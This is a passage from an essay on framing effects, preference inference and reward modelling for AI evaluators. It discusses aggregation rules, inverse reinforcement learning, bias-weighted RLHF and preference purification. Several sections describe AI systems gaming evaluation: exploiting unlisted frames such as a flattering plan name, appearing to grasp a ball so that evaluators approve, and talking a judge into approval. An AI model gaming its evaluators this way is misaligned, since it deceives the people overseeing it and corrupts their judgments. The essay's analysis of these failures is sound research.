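| Fixed frame, lives saved | 28% for the gamble | 26% for the gamble |
| Fixed frame, lives lost | 78% for the gamble | 59% for the gamble |
| Average over both frames | 53% for the gamble | 43% for the gamble |
| Lowest approval | Gamble 28%, sure programme 22% | Gamble 26%, sure programme 41% |
| Agreement across frames | 28% rank the gamble higher, 22% the sure programme, 50% neither | 26% rank the gamble higher, 41% the sure programme, 33% neither |
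| Consistent choosers only | 56% for the gamble | 39% for the gamble |

The two fixed frames give opposite majorities in both samples, so a designer who picks one frame largely determines the answer. Averaging the answers across frames favours the gamble among the 1981 students and the sure programme among the Mechanical Turk workers, as does counting only the people who choose consistently. The difference between the samples could partly be chance, but it would be unwise to treat 56% as a fact about how people in general judge the problem.

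Averaging and consistent choosers favour the same option in both columns because, with equal weights, the average combines the consistent choosers' result with an even split among switchers. For the 1981 students, this is 0.5 × 56% + 0.5 × 50% = 53%. The majority among consistent choosers is always at least as large as the majority in the average. Picking the option whose lowest approval across frames is higher also gives the same winner, since under monotonicity an option's lowest approval is the share of people who always choose it.

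This agreement can break down if the average weights the frames unequally or if a decision needs more than a simple majority. Among the 1981 students, the average falls below 50% once the wording about deaths gets less than 44% of the weight. In the pension data, the equally weighted average is 67.5%, compared with 77.7% among consistent employees, so a rule requiring 70% support would reject enrolment based on the average but accept it based on the consistent employees.

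### Frames that nobody listed

All five rules depend on a decision about which descriptions are equivalent. Bernheim and Rangel's test is to ask what changes when a planner chooses for the person. If the choice is between a red and a green car, the colour matters to the person in the same way whoever chooses, so it is part of the option. But if the person would choose differently a day earlier, the timing is part of the act of choosing. The planner can't reproduce it by handing over the car, so it counts as a frame.

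The test suits evaluator models quite well, since they are also used to decide on someone's behalf. By this standard, the wording of the disease problem is a frame, because whether a judge read about deaths or survivors makes no difference to the people who live or die. A hospital plan's official name is harder to classify. It is a frame if only the judge sees it, but it is part of what the plan does to patients if they will see it on every letter and find it frightening. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw the line in different places, but argue that their method at least shows where the disagreement comes from.

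An AI system optimized for the score has a reason to find frames that nobody listed. Suppose it calls the gamble the "Hope Programme", the designer has not listed names as frames, and the name raises support by 10 points in both wordings. The name then passes through every rule:

| Rule | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed frame, lives saved | 28% | 38% |
| Fixed frame, lives lost | 78% | 88% |
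| Average | 53% | 63% |
| Lowest approval | 28% | 38% |
| Share who rank the gamble higher in both frames | 28% | 38% |
| Consistent choosers | 56% | 76% |

The result for consistent choosers rises by 20 points, twice the effect of the name itself, because the method divides by the share of people who are consistent, which is half. The more strongly the listed frames sway people, the fewer consistent choosers remain and the more an unlisted frame can raise the result. If only 25% of people were consistent, a 10-point effect would raise it by 40 points. A designer who chose this rule as a safeguard against framing would have made the system's use of an unlisted frame more effective.

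Adding the name to the list closes this gap but can create other problems. Under unambiguous choice, each additional frame either leaves the ranking unchanged or removes comparisons from it. The lowest approval either falls or stays the same, and the average changes with the new weights. A longer list therefore protects better against clever wording but can make a model less able to reach a decision. The designer could instead reduce each description to a fixed set of facts, but an AI system that helps extract the facts could still influence which ones are included.

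### When people remember their first answer

To find out whether the person behind a digital twin is consistent, a designer has to ask them the same question in both frames. The person may remember their first answer when giving the second. Goldin and Reck cite work showing that the order of the frames can affect people's choices.

If half of the switchers in the disease problem repeated their first answer, and half of all respondents saw each wording first, 40.5% of people would appear to choose the gamble consistently and 34.5% the sure programme. The apparent share of consistent choosers would rise from 50% to 75%, and the share of them who favour the gamble would fall from 56% to 54%.

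If everyone sees the wording about lives saved first, the switchers who repeat their first answer all count as consistent supporters of the sure programme. That group grows from 22% to 47%, and only 37% of those who appear consistent favour the gamble, so the order of the questions has reversed the majority. Waiting a few weeks between questions would probably reduce the problem, but people's circumstances or opinions could change in the meantime.

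### Discarding only choices that rest on a misunderstanding

Designers might hope to avoid many of these difficulties by identifying which answers are mistakes. Bernheim thinks this is legitimate only if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, and would otherwise have chosen differently. He calls this kind of misunderstanding characterization failure.

For example, a woman has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has forgotten about the pears and picks the yellow box because she thinks it holds bananas. If she would take the apples after looking inside both boxes, her choice was a mistake, and someone choosing for her should ignore it. If she would still take the yellow box because she prefers pears to apples, her choice was right even though she was mistaken about what the box held.

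A financial example is closer to framing. One asset is a $10 investment that earns 6% a day, compounded daily, for 15 days. Another pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth almost exactly the same, so a person who would pay much more for one than for the other is responding to the description. Bernheim doesn't consider this enough to discard either answer. But if the person also fails a test on compound interest, the designer has a reason to ignore the answer about the first asset and keep the answer about the second.

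He defends such a strict standard by arguing that a conflict between two answers does not show that either is wrong. He thinks people probably construct their preferences when they have to choose, so two conflicting answers could both be well informed. Calling one of them a mistake because it conflicts with the person's "true preferences" is circular, since those preferences can be learned only from choices that someone has already decided are not mistakes.

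Bernheim applies this standard to a study by Chetty, Looney and Kroft, which found that shoppers bought less when shops included sales tax in the displayed price. The researchers treated purchases made without the tax on display as mistakes, although most shoppers they surveyed knew about the tax. Bernheim argues that the shoppers may have forgotten the tax at the shelf, or the price label may have made them think differently about giving money to the government. The study did not show which explanation was right, so he thinks it did not justify discarding those purchases.

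In the disease problem, a designer following this approach could ask respondents how many people die if exactly 200 of the 600 are saved. Someone who answers 400 and still switches programmes when the framing changes has shown no misunderstanding. Both choices would then count, so the designer would have to leave the programmes unranked for that person. If most switchers answered correctly, the correction would remove very little of the framing effect.

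The main objection is that deciding what counts as a misunderstanding also requires a standard. Some respondents may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". A designer could call this a misreading and discard their answers, or could blame the incomplete description and accept that they answered a different question. Designers could also disagree about how much understanding to require. A respondent may know that 400 people will die and still not think about them when reading about the 200 survivors. Bernheim allows evidence about attention and memory, so a designer could argue that these respondents overlooked the deaths. But another designer could argue that people who read about 400 deaths overlooked the survivors. A strict definition of misunderstanding would probably leave both answers in place, while a looser one could rule out either.

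Choosing a setting in which people do understand their options raises a similar problem. Bernheim imagines a man who would save nothing for retirement if left alone, but 10% of his income after seeing advertisements with happy pensioners on cruise ships. Neither choice is well informed. The man then works through the decision with an expert who explains the consequences without recommending anything, and decides to save 8%. Bernheim would count this last choice and ignore the others. He would also accept the advertisements as a second-best policy if the man, after talking to the expert, would choose saving 10% over saving nothing. But the expert has to decide which consequences to explain, in what order and in which words, and each of those decisions could introduce another frame.

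## Corrections that infer a judgment behind the bias

A designer can also treat a person's conflicting answers as evidence of a latent judgment that the frames distort. The designer starts with a theory of the distortion, fits the distortion and the latent judgment together to the recorded answers, and uses only the latent judgment as the score. The fitted model can still predict people's answers in each frame, but its score is the same in all of them. If this worked, the designer would get frame invariance without needing a rule for combining contradictory answers.

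### Inferring preferences from biased choices

The approach grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer from someone's behavior what reward they are pursuing. These methods usually assume that people choose the best option available, apart from random error. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that the inference goes wrong when the errors are systematic. If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, such a method will infer that the person values smoking, even though it may predict the next cigarette very well.

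Evans and colleagues instead modelled people who can have false beliefs and give in to temptation. In their model of temptation, a reward that is d days away might count for only 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Then $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. On the 30th day, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

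In one of their examples, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Another branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense if she wanted donuts all along. It makes more sense if she preferred the café and did not foresee the temptation. Beth, who does foresee it, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. A computer program takes many combinations of preferences, beliefs, susceptibility to temptation and random error, calculates how likely each is to produce the observed route, and updates the probability of each combination accordingly.

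The program can therefore infer that someone prefers an option they seldom choose. After three trips in which a person ate donuts twice and went to the café once, it gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. They present this as agreement with the program, but with so few participants, 54% cannot be statistically distinguished from an even split. A separate experiment gives better support, because people who already had evidence that Alice liked the café rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of her route.

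The inference works because the theory of temptation predicts specific behavior, such as detours around donut shops. The inference also includes a decision about which wishes count, since the program treats the preference without discounting as the real one. Evans and colleagues list framing effects among people's systematic errors but do not model them.

Prospect theory could play the same role for the disease problem, with its reference point and its value curve that flattens as the numbers grow. If a designer treats both as distortions and removes them, every life counts equally, and the latent judgment is indifference because both programmes save 200 people on average. Another designer might treat only the shift in reference point as a distortion and accept the flattening curve as the person's real attitude to risk. This designer still has to pick one of the two reference points, and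 that choice determines whether the latent judgment favours the sure programme or the gamble. All three versions predict the same answers from the students, so no one can tell from the data which part of the theory describes the distortion.

### Predicting behaviour and inferring a mental state

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, give the general argument for inferring what lies behind behaviour. They imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so keeps only a few small bags in the house. Because these disappear quickly, the pantry starts ordering large ones. It predicts very well what the owner will eat, but it hasn't learned what the owner wants to eat.

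They call this an inversion problem, because the designer has to work backwards from behaviour to a mental state that the data do not measure. More data will improve the predictions but won't solve the problem without some understanding of how the mental state leads to the behaviour. They compare it to a submarine's sonar, which records only how long sound takes to return, so the crew needs physics to convert those times into distances.

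Kleinberg and colleagues' example of a radiologist is closer to an evaluator model. Errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a radiologist's shift than at the start. An algorithm that learns to predict the radiologist's diagnoses will also learn to predict those made when tired, though its developer presumably wants the radiologist's expert opinion. As far as they know, none of the algorithms that automate medical judgments account for fatigue, and their developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

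But fatigue is easier to correct than framing. A developer with the right records could give less weight to diagnoses from the end of a shift, because everyone agrees that tiredness makes radiologists worse. In the disease problem, nobody can say which wording makes people's judgment worse. Sonar is also easier to correct, because engineers can check its distances against objects at known positions.

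Sometimes there is evidence that one kind of answer is more careful than another. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook in which the algorithm that ranks posts placed posts by friends of another race below those by friends of the user's own race. Yet users told researchers that they wanted to see both groups' posts about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends, a choice users make more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results suggest that the ranking algorithm had learned from hasty clicks that users would not defend.

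A designer could run a similar test on framing by giving people more time. If their answers about deaths moved towards their answers about survivors, but not the other way round, this would be some evidence that the wording about deaths causes the distortion. This inference would still depend on slower answers being better, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that quick, automatic responses can beat deliberate ones when people have had plenty of practice in a predictable environment.

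### Modelling what the judge believes

A less ambitious approach is to infer only what the judge believed when giving the answer. In an early experiment on human feedback, an AI system was supposed to pick up a ball with a simulated robot hand. Sometimes it only held the hand in front of the ball, and evaluators watching on video approved because they thought it had succeeded. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating this approval as a judgment of what the evaluators believed they saw. The developer would then learn that people value grasping the ball, and would not reward the system for only appearing to grasp it.

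In their mathematical model, an outcome has several features, and a person's score for it is the sum

b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + bₙrₙ

where bᵢ is how strongly the person believes feature i is present and rᵢ is how much they value it. If the developer knows the beliefs, the scores become equations for the values. The developer can then combine those values with the features that are really present, and so work out what score a better-informed person would have given.

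In one of their examples, a programmer evaluates code. Valid code is worth 4 points to the programmer, and a security vulnerability subtracts 6. The programmer misses a vulnerability in a valid piece of code and gives the code 4. If the programmer never notices any vulnerability, the feedback fits every possible value for r, including a positive one, so the developer could end up rewarding vulnerabilities. But if the programmer notices a vulnerability in another valid piece of code and gives that code −2, the developer can infer that a vulnerability subtracts 6 points and correct the first score to −2 as well. The evaluator therefore has to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time, but not every instance of it.

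This would remove a framing effect that came from a misunderstanding. If a respondent takes "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will live, the developer can attribute the answer to that more hopeful outcome. But suppose another respondent knows that exactly 200 people will live and 400 will die in both versions. Because this respondent's beliefs about the outcome are the same in both frames, the formula gives both the same score, even though the respondent's answers differ. To fit the answers, the developer has to add a feature such as "the description mentions deaths" and give it a value. The model can then predict the framing effect, but the developer can't tell from it whether the feature is a distortion or something the respondent cares about.

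The method also requires the developer to know what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré suggest that a language model could supply this information. The developer could instruct the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a version from before it finished training, which might miss the same things people miss. They call these ideas preliminary and do not test them. The digital twins in earlier experiments were often better informed than the people they represented, so an instruction alone may not reproduce human blind spots well.

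### Giving less weight to choices that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested a correction of this kind in the training of language models. They assume that people have true preferences that cognitive biases can obscure. Their starting point is the usual formula for reward models, with one extra quantity, β:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

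Here r is the latent value of a response, and β measures how reliably people choose the response with the higher value. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows they choose the better response more and more consistently. Developers normally use one β for all the data. Horter and colleagues instead give each label its own value,

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where D is a language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that bias influenced the choice. θ is the level of D at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. On the larger of their two datasets they used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, which makes the formula work almost like a switch:

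| Estimated probability of bias, D | Weight, β |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 |

That dataset contains about 29,000 test questions on 29 cognitive biases. The training had five steps:

1. They reduced each question to a pair of answers, the least biased option and the most biased one, and treated the least biased as correct.
2. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four.
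3. A language model compared the two answers in both orders and estimated which was more biased, which gave D. For each bias, they checked it on 20 labelled examples and reversed its estimates if it was systematically wrong.
4. They trained a reward model on the simulated labels, using the weights from the formula.
5. They trained a second language model by reinforcement learning to give answers that the reward model scored highly, then tested it on new questions.

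The trained model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any of this training. With the same β for every label, accuracy fell to about 2%, because the model learned the biased answers almost perfectly. Four fixed values of β and random values all did about equally badly.

No fixed value of β corrects the bias. Suppose a question has three biased labels and one unbiased label, and let Δ be the score of the correct answer minus the score of the biased one. A reward model with a single β fits these labels best when logistic(βΔ) = 1/4, which gives Δ = −ln 3/β. This is negative for every positive β, so changing β alters the size of the gap but not which answer scores higher. With separate weights, the correct answer scores higher only if the weight on its one label is more than three times the weight on each biased label. In the table above, a D of 0.3 for the correct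 answer and 0.5 for the biased one gives a ratio well above three.

The method also held up when Horter and colleagues changed the share of biased labels:

| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Accuracy with a fixed weight | Accuracy with weights based on D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A second base model improved from 45.8% to 60.0%, and the training did not significantly reduce performance on an unrelated test of truthfulness. On the smaller dataset, accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for fixed weights. The improvement over the untrained model on this dataset was not statistically significant, but the test had only 21 questions.

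### What the experiment recovered

The gains depended heavily on how well the language model detected bias. Compared with fixed weights, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias where the model identified the more biased answer over 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds where it did little better than guessing.

The detector has to identify which answer is biased, not just which questions are likely to provoke bias. In another test on the smaller dataset, Horter and colleagues based the weight only on whether the question was likely to provoke bias, ignoring which answer the annotator chose. Accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed weight. The calculation predicts this, since both answers to a question then get the same weight and the biased labels still outnumber the others by three to one.

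For many of the questions in these datasets, that is a reasonable demand. In the earlier problem about a person's job and activist group, for example, an annotator who thinks the combination more likely than the job alone has made a mistake. But the annotators were simulated, and "unbiased" meant agreeing with an answer key, so no person's latent judgment was involved. The experiment shows that a language model's knowledge of common biases can help a reward model find correct answers when most of the labels are wrong, but not that the method finds out what a person really thinks.

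Horter and colleagues write that their system learned to avoid biases without privileged information about them. That claim seems too strong, because they used 20 labelled examples for each of 29 biases (580 in total) to correct the detector on the larger dataset. They also chose k and θ by testing which values worked best against known correct answers. A designer who wanted to do the same for framing would need examples in which someone had already decided which choice was distorted.

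The disease problem shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose 100 people see each wording and choose as the 1981 students did. The reward model receives only the facts, and the detector gives a weight of zero to every choice it considers biased and a weight of one to the rest. Three detectors, each with a plausible theory of the bias, would produce these results:

| Choices the detector treats as biased | Remaining choices: gamble, sure programme | Support for the gamble |
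|---|---|---|
| The gamble, when the wording mentions deaths | 28, 94 | 23% |
| The sure programme, when the wording mentions lives saved | 106, 22 | 83% |
| Both of these | 28, 22 | 56% |

The first two results fall outside the range from 28% to 78% that people gave in either frame. In both, the detector overcorrects because it discards only the choices that go along with one wording and keeps those that go against it. The third result equals the earlier figure for consistent choosers, because the detector keeps only the choices that go against the wording.

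### Many values fit the same behaviour

A better detector or a larger dataset may not remove the difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it would remain even if the designer knew everything a person would ever do.

A person can be modelled as a reward and a planner. The reward is what the person values, and the planner is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. Observers see only the behaviour, and they have to find a reward and a planner that together produce it.

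A man who always takes an umbrella when it rains may want to stay dry and be good at getting what he wants. Or he may want to get wet and always choose the worst way to get what he wants. Perhaps he has no preference and takes the umbrella out of habit, or perhaps he values carrying an umbrella in the rain for its own sake. All four explanations predict the same behaviour on every rainy day, so watching him for longer will not show which is right.

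Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway. Without further assumptions, behaviour is therefore no evidence of what a person values. An AI system that acts on its best guess of the reward also has no protection if that guess is bad, because whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half of the worst possible loss.

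Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, and the habit of getting wet on purpose sounds needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes a thing, and argue in three steps that simplicity does not help:

- Any pair of planner and reward can be used to compute the behaviour, by applying one to the other. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
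- Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour. One has a reward of zero and a planner that lists what the person does. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner just picks the highest reward.
- A sensible pair contains extra information, such as how far anchoring changes what a person will pay for chocolate and whether it affects wine less. It is therefore probably more complex than the absurd ones.

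A search for the simplest explanation would thus tend to return an absurd one. Reversing both parts of a sensible pair also barely lengthens the program, so simplicity can't distinguish a person who pursues their values from one who has the opposite values and always acts against them.

The third step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. Their results also depend on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible pair is very short. They consider such languages unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. Even if the conjecture were false, the reversed pair would still be about as simple as the sensible one.

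People do infer each other's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They say people can't have learned these from observation alone. But the assumptions vary. People disagree about the rational answer to some well-known puzzles about risk, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values. So if a designer asks a judge which of two answers was the mistake, the reply may depend on how the question was worded.

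### A judge who approves in one frame and rejects in the other

Suppose a judge rejects the gamble when the description mentions lives saved and approves it when the description mentions deaths. At least five explanations fit:

| What the judge values | What the frames do | Latent judgment of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Saving some people for certain | The wording about deaths distorts the judgment | Reject |
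| A chance of saving everyone | The wording about lives saved distorts the judgment | Approve |
| Neither programme more than the other | Both wordings push the judge one way or the other | None |
| Not choosing something described as letting people die | Nothing is distorted | Depends on the description |
| As many deaths as possible | The judge misunderstands how to bring them about | Unclear |

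Any sensible designer would dismiss the last row, which is included only to show how little the data exclude. The first two are much harder to choose between. The fourth is less strange than it may look, since a doctor who has to tell families about the decision might reasonably care how it sounds. If that is the judge's concern, a correction that ignores the wording removes part of what the judge values.

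Asking about more cases does not settle the matter either. Suppose people answer 100 questions in two frames each, and assume that each frame shifts every answer by the same amount on a suitable scale:

answer = latent judgment of the question + distortion of the frame

The designer has 200 answers and only 102 unknowns but still can't determine the unknowns, because adding 10 to every latent judgment and subtracting 10 from both distortions leaves all 200 answers unchanged. The designer can work out the gap between the two frames and which questions get more support than others, but not whether support for any particular option is really above or below one half, which is what the designer wants to know about the gamble.

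For some purposes a ranking is enough, and a distortion that affects every option equally leaves the ranking intact. In the earlier hospital example, however, the plain wording favoured one plan and the flattering wording favoured the other, so the designer would have to decide which wording shows the latent judgment. Most people would trust the plain wording, but that choice is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

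### Whether weak assumptions are enough

AI safety researchers sometimes call the remaining task the "easy goal inference problem": given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in any situation, produce a reasonable account of what the person wants. Despite the name, nobody has a general solution. Greater accuracy does not help, since a perfect prediction of the person's behaviour includes all their mistakes. To do better than imitate the person, a system needs a theory of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and that theory may be as hard to write as a complete description of the person.

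One answer is that the problem is hard only in the general case. When someone drives to work, an observer can safely assume that they want to get there and that any wrong turns are mistakes. That assumption is much less safe when the person is deciding how to design a city or whether to risk 200 lives for a chance of saving 600.

Another answer is that a fairly weak assumption could rule out the absurd explanations, and data could then narrow down the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope for this, and mention a promising attempt in which a flexible planner starts out nearly rational and adapts to fit the behaviour of someone with systematic biases. Shah and colleagues explored this approach in a 2019 paper, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, with mixed results. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones,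 but the approximate planner that made learning possible lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan showed in 2022 that, in the worst case, a tiny error in a theory of people's mistakes can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the values inferred with it. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the values grows at most in proportion to the error in the theory. If those assumptions hold, designers don't need a perfect account of human bias, and each improvement in psychology should bring the inferred values closer to the real ones.

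These replies are fairly convincing against the man who wants to get wet, but less helpful with the disease problem. Assuming that people are nearly rational rules out a judge who wants as many deaths as possible, but both programmes save 200 people on average, so a nearly rational person could prefer either. Hong and colleagues' result concerns errors in the theory of how people with given values behave. A designer who blames the wrong frame can predict every answer correctly and still have a theory that is badly wrong about how people who really prefer the gamble respond to each wording. Good predictions therefore don't show that the designer is in the favourable case.

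Evidence about how people reach their answers could narrow the possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that his cards are better. She would call in either case. But if an observer could read the procedure in her head and see that it calculates the odds from the cards, the first explanation would be much more likely. The observer would have to know what each part of the procedure represents, and working that out from a human brain is itself a hard problem.

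Researchers have continued to infer mental states in settings where mistakes are easier to discover. *MindZero* (2026) treats the task as estimating a user's current beliefs and goals from everything the user has done so far, so that an AI system can offer help. The full calculation is often impractical because the system would have to work out how a person would act in each of infinitely many possible mental states. But an assistant that guesses a goal wrongly may find out from what the user does next, whereas a judge who has given two conflicting answers to the disease problem may do nothing afterwards that shows which one was distorted.

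Ludwig and Mullainathan, who co-wrote *The Inversion Problem*, have since proposed involving the person more directly. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that algorithms could act as thought partners and help people get closer to a considered view of their own. The person would then decide which answer to keep, instead of having it inferred from a theory of their biases.

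## What could justify a correction

A designer can't tell from recorded answers alone which of two conflicting judgments to keep, so a correction needs some other justification. Suppose Ruth, a hospital administrator, faces the disease problem twice. She chooses the sure programme when the wording mentions lives saved and the gamble when it mentions deaths. A designer who wants the evaluator model to give one answer for both wordings could argue that Ruth misunderstood the facts, broke a rule of rational choice, or would reject one of her answers by her own standards.

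### A mistake about the facts

Perhaps Ruth took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. If there is evidence that this misreading changed her choice, Bernheim's standard lets the designer ignore that choice and use the one she makes once she knows that exactly 400 people will die. This is the least controversial kind of correction because it changes Ruth's beliefs but not her values.

Even critics of most other corrections accept some of this kind. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) give the example of energy companies that sell an identical product under complicated tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the company that would charge them least. It seems safe to call this a mistake, since they would presumably rather pay less for the same energy. But that judgment relies on the fact that the tariffs can be ranked by price,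 whatever the customer thinks of them. Infante and colleagues point out that there is no such ranking for the choice between an apple and a Mars bar.

Judgments of a hospital plan involve both kinds of question. If the wording makes Ruth think the more expensive of two plans is the cheaper one, a designer may correct her. If she understands both descriptions of the sure programme and her choice still changes with the wording, then under this justification the designer may not correct her.

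### A broken rule of rational choice

Ruth has also violated invariance. A designer who accepts invariance as a rule of rational choice can conclude that at least one of her answers must be rejected, but cannot tell which one from the rule alone.

Infante and colleagues use an experiment on coffee mugs to illustrate the difficulty. Some students received a mug and said at what prices they would sell it back. Others said at what prices they would take the money instead of a mug. Both groups could go home with the same things, yet the median value of the mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Being told that you already own a mug hardly seems a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. But this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

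More formal rules of rationality have the same limitation. In a well-known puzzle, the Allais paradox, people make two choices:

- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, with nothing otherwise.

Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 in the second. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, an option's value is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Let u be the value of $500,000 and v the value of $2,500,000, and let winning nothing have a value of 0. The certain sum is then better if u > 0.10v + 0.89u, which simplifies to 0.11u > 0.10v. The same condition determines whether the 11% chance is better in the second choice. Choosing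 the smaller prize both times or the larger prize both times is therefore consistent with the theory, but mixing the two is not.

Likewise, invariance allows Ruth's model to favour the sure programme in both wordings or the gamble in both, and rules out only the pair of answers she gave.

Consistency has practical value because inconsistent choices can be exploited. Someone who controlled the wording could talk about deaths and charge Ruth a small fee to switch from the sure programme to the gamble, then talk about survivors and charge her again to switch back, repeating this until she ran out of money. An AI system that rewords its plans to raise its score takes advantage of the same weakness. But Ruth would be safe if she settled on either programme, so the danger gives the designer a reason to want a consistent answer but not to prefer a particular one.

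### The judge's own standards

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that policies should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Suppose Ruth believes that nobody should gamble with lives they could save for certain. Her choice of the gamble then conflicts with her own principle, so a designer can ignore that choice without imposing anyone else's values. Unlike invariance, this justification can identify which answer is wrong. It also means the designer must not overrule an answer that Ruth would defend, however irrational it looks.

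But Ruth's standards may depend on the wording too. After reading about survivors, she might say that you don't gamble with people's lives. After reading about deaths, she might say that you don't write off 400 people without trying to save them.

Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes a reply to Sunstein about a patient called Thomas. His doctor emphasises the benefits of an operation, and Thomas agrees to it, believing this is the right decision. Shortly before the surgery he looks at a medical website that uses the opposite frame, and he may now wish he had decided differently. His approval straight after the doctor's advice is therefore weak evidence that he is better off by his own standards. An AI system that had talked a judge into approving its plan could cite the same kind of approval in its defence.

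### The rational agent inside the person

Economists who correct people's choices often try to work out what a person would prefer if they reasoned correctly, an approach known as preference purification. Thaler and Sunstein, for example, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The latent judgments a designer infers by modelling a person's biases are purified preferences in this sense.

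Infante and colleagues argue that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, but the shell's limited attention and weak self-control stop the agent from acting on them. Economists who use the approach don't literally believe people are like this, but Infante and colleagues object that the method only makes sense if people are, and that psychology offers no evidence for it.

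Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) make three linked criticisms in *‘On the Econ within’*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman. One is that latent preferences do not help explain behaviour. If customers in a cafeteria choose whichever food is most prominent, a psychologist can explain this by how the display directs their attention and how attention affects the weight they give to taste or health. Calling one distribution of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation.

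They also object that economists define errors as departures from correct reasoning without saying what that reasoning is or how it would produce preferences that stay the same in every context. Correct reasoning may not always lead to a single ranking. Even with unlimited time and intelligence, Ruth might find good reasons both for saving 200 people with certainty and for trying to save all 600. If she then follows whichever reason the wording emphasises, she has not necessarily made an error that a correction could remove.

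Thaler and Sunstein come close to conceding this. They write that if the arrangement of the food strongly affects what customers choose, the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". If so, it is hard to see which preferences a planner should consult to make those customers better off as judged by themselves.

Hausman agreed that there is no inner agent but denied that purification needs one. In his example, a man named Joe sometimes chooses cake over fruit, though he cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges. According to Hausman, these ordinary facts are enough to show that Joe would prefer fruit if he were rational.

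Infante and colleagues answer by adding detail to the story. Joe cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. In the cafeteria, with the cake in front of him, he weighs these considerations and chooses the cake. Later, seeing his waistline in the mirror, he weighs them differently and regrets his choice. If he had been unable to afford the cake, he might equally have regretted having the fruit instead. Hausman wants an account of what matters most to Joe that Joe himself can affirm, but what Joe affirms depends on where he is when someone asks him. Asking him which situation best represents his true self doesn't help, because that answer could change too.

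This answer is persuasive if Joe really does regret the fruit as well as the cake, which someone could investigate. If he regretted the cake at breakfast, at work and even in the cafeteria ten minutes later, and never regretted the fruit, Hausman's conclusion would look reasonable. The same goes for Ruth. Infante and colleagues claim only that there is no general reason to expect people to have preferences that don't depend on context, so people may still have such preferences in particular cases.

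Hausman also suggested running experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that researchers have struggled to find an unbiased method. People choosing between two options may pick one, yet put a higher price on the other when they value each separately. Neither method is obviously the biased one. Developers of reward models face a version of this problem, since some ask annotators to compare two replies and others ask them to rate each reply separately.

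### Coherence without an inner agent

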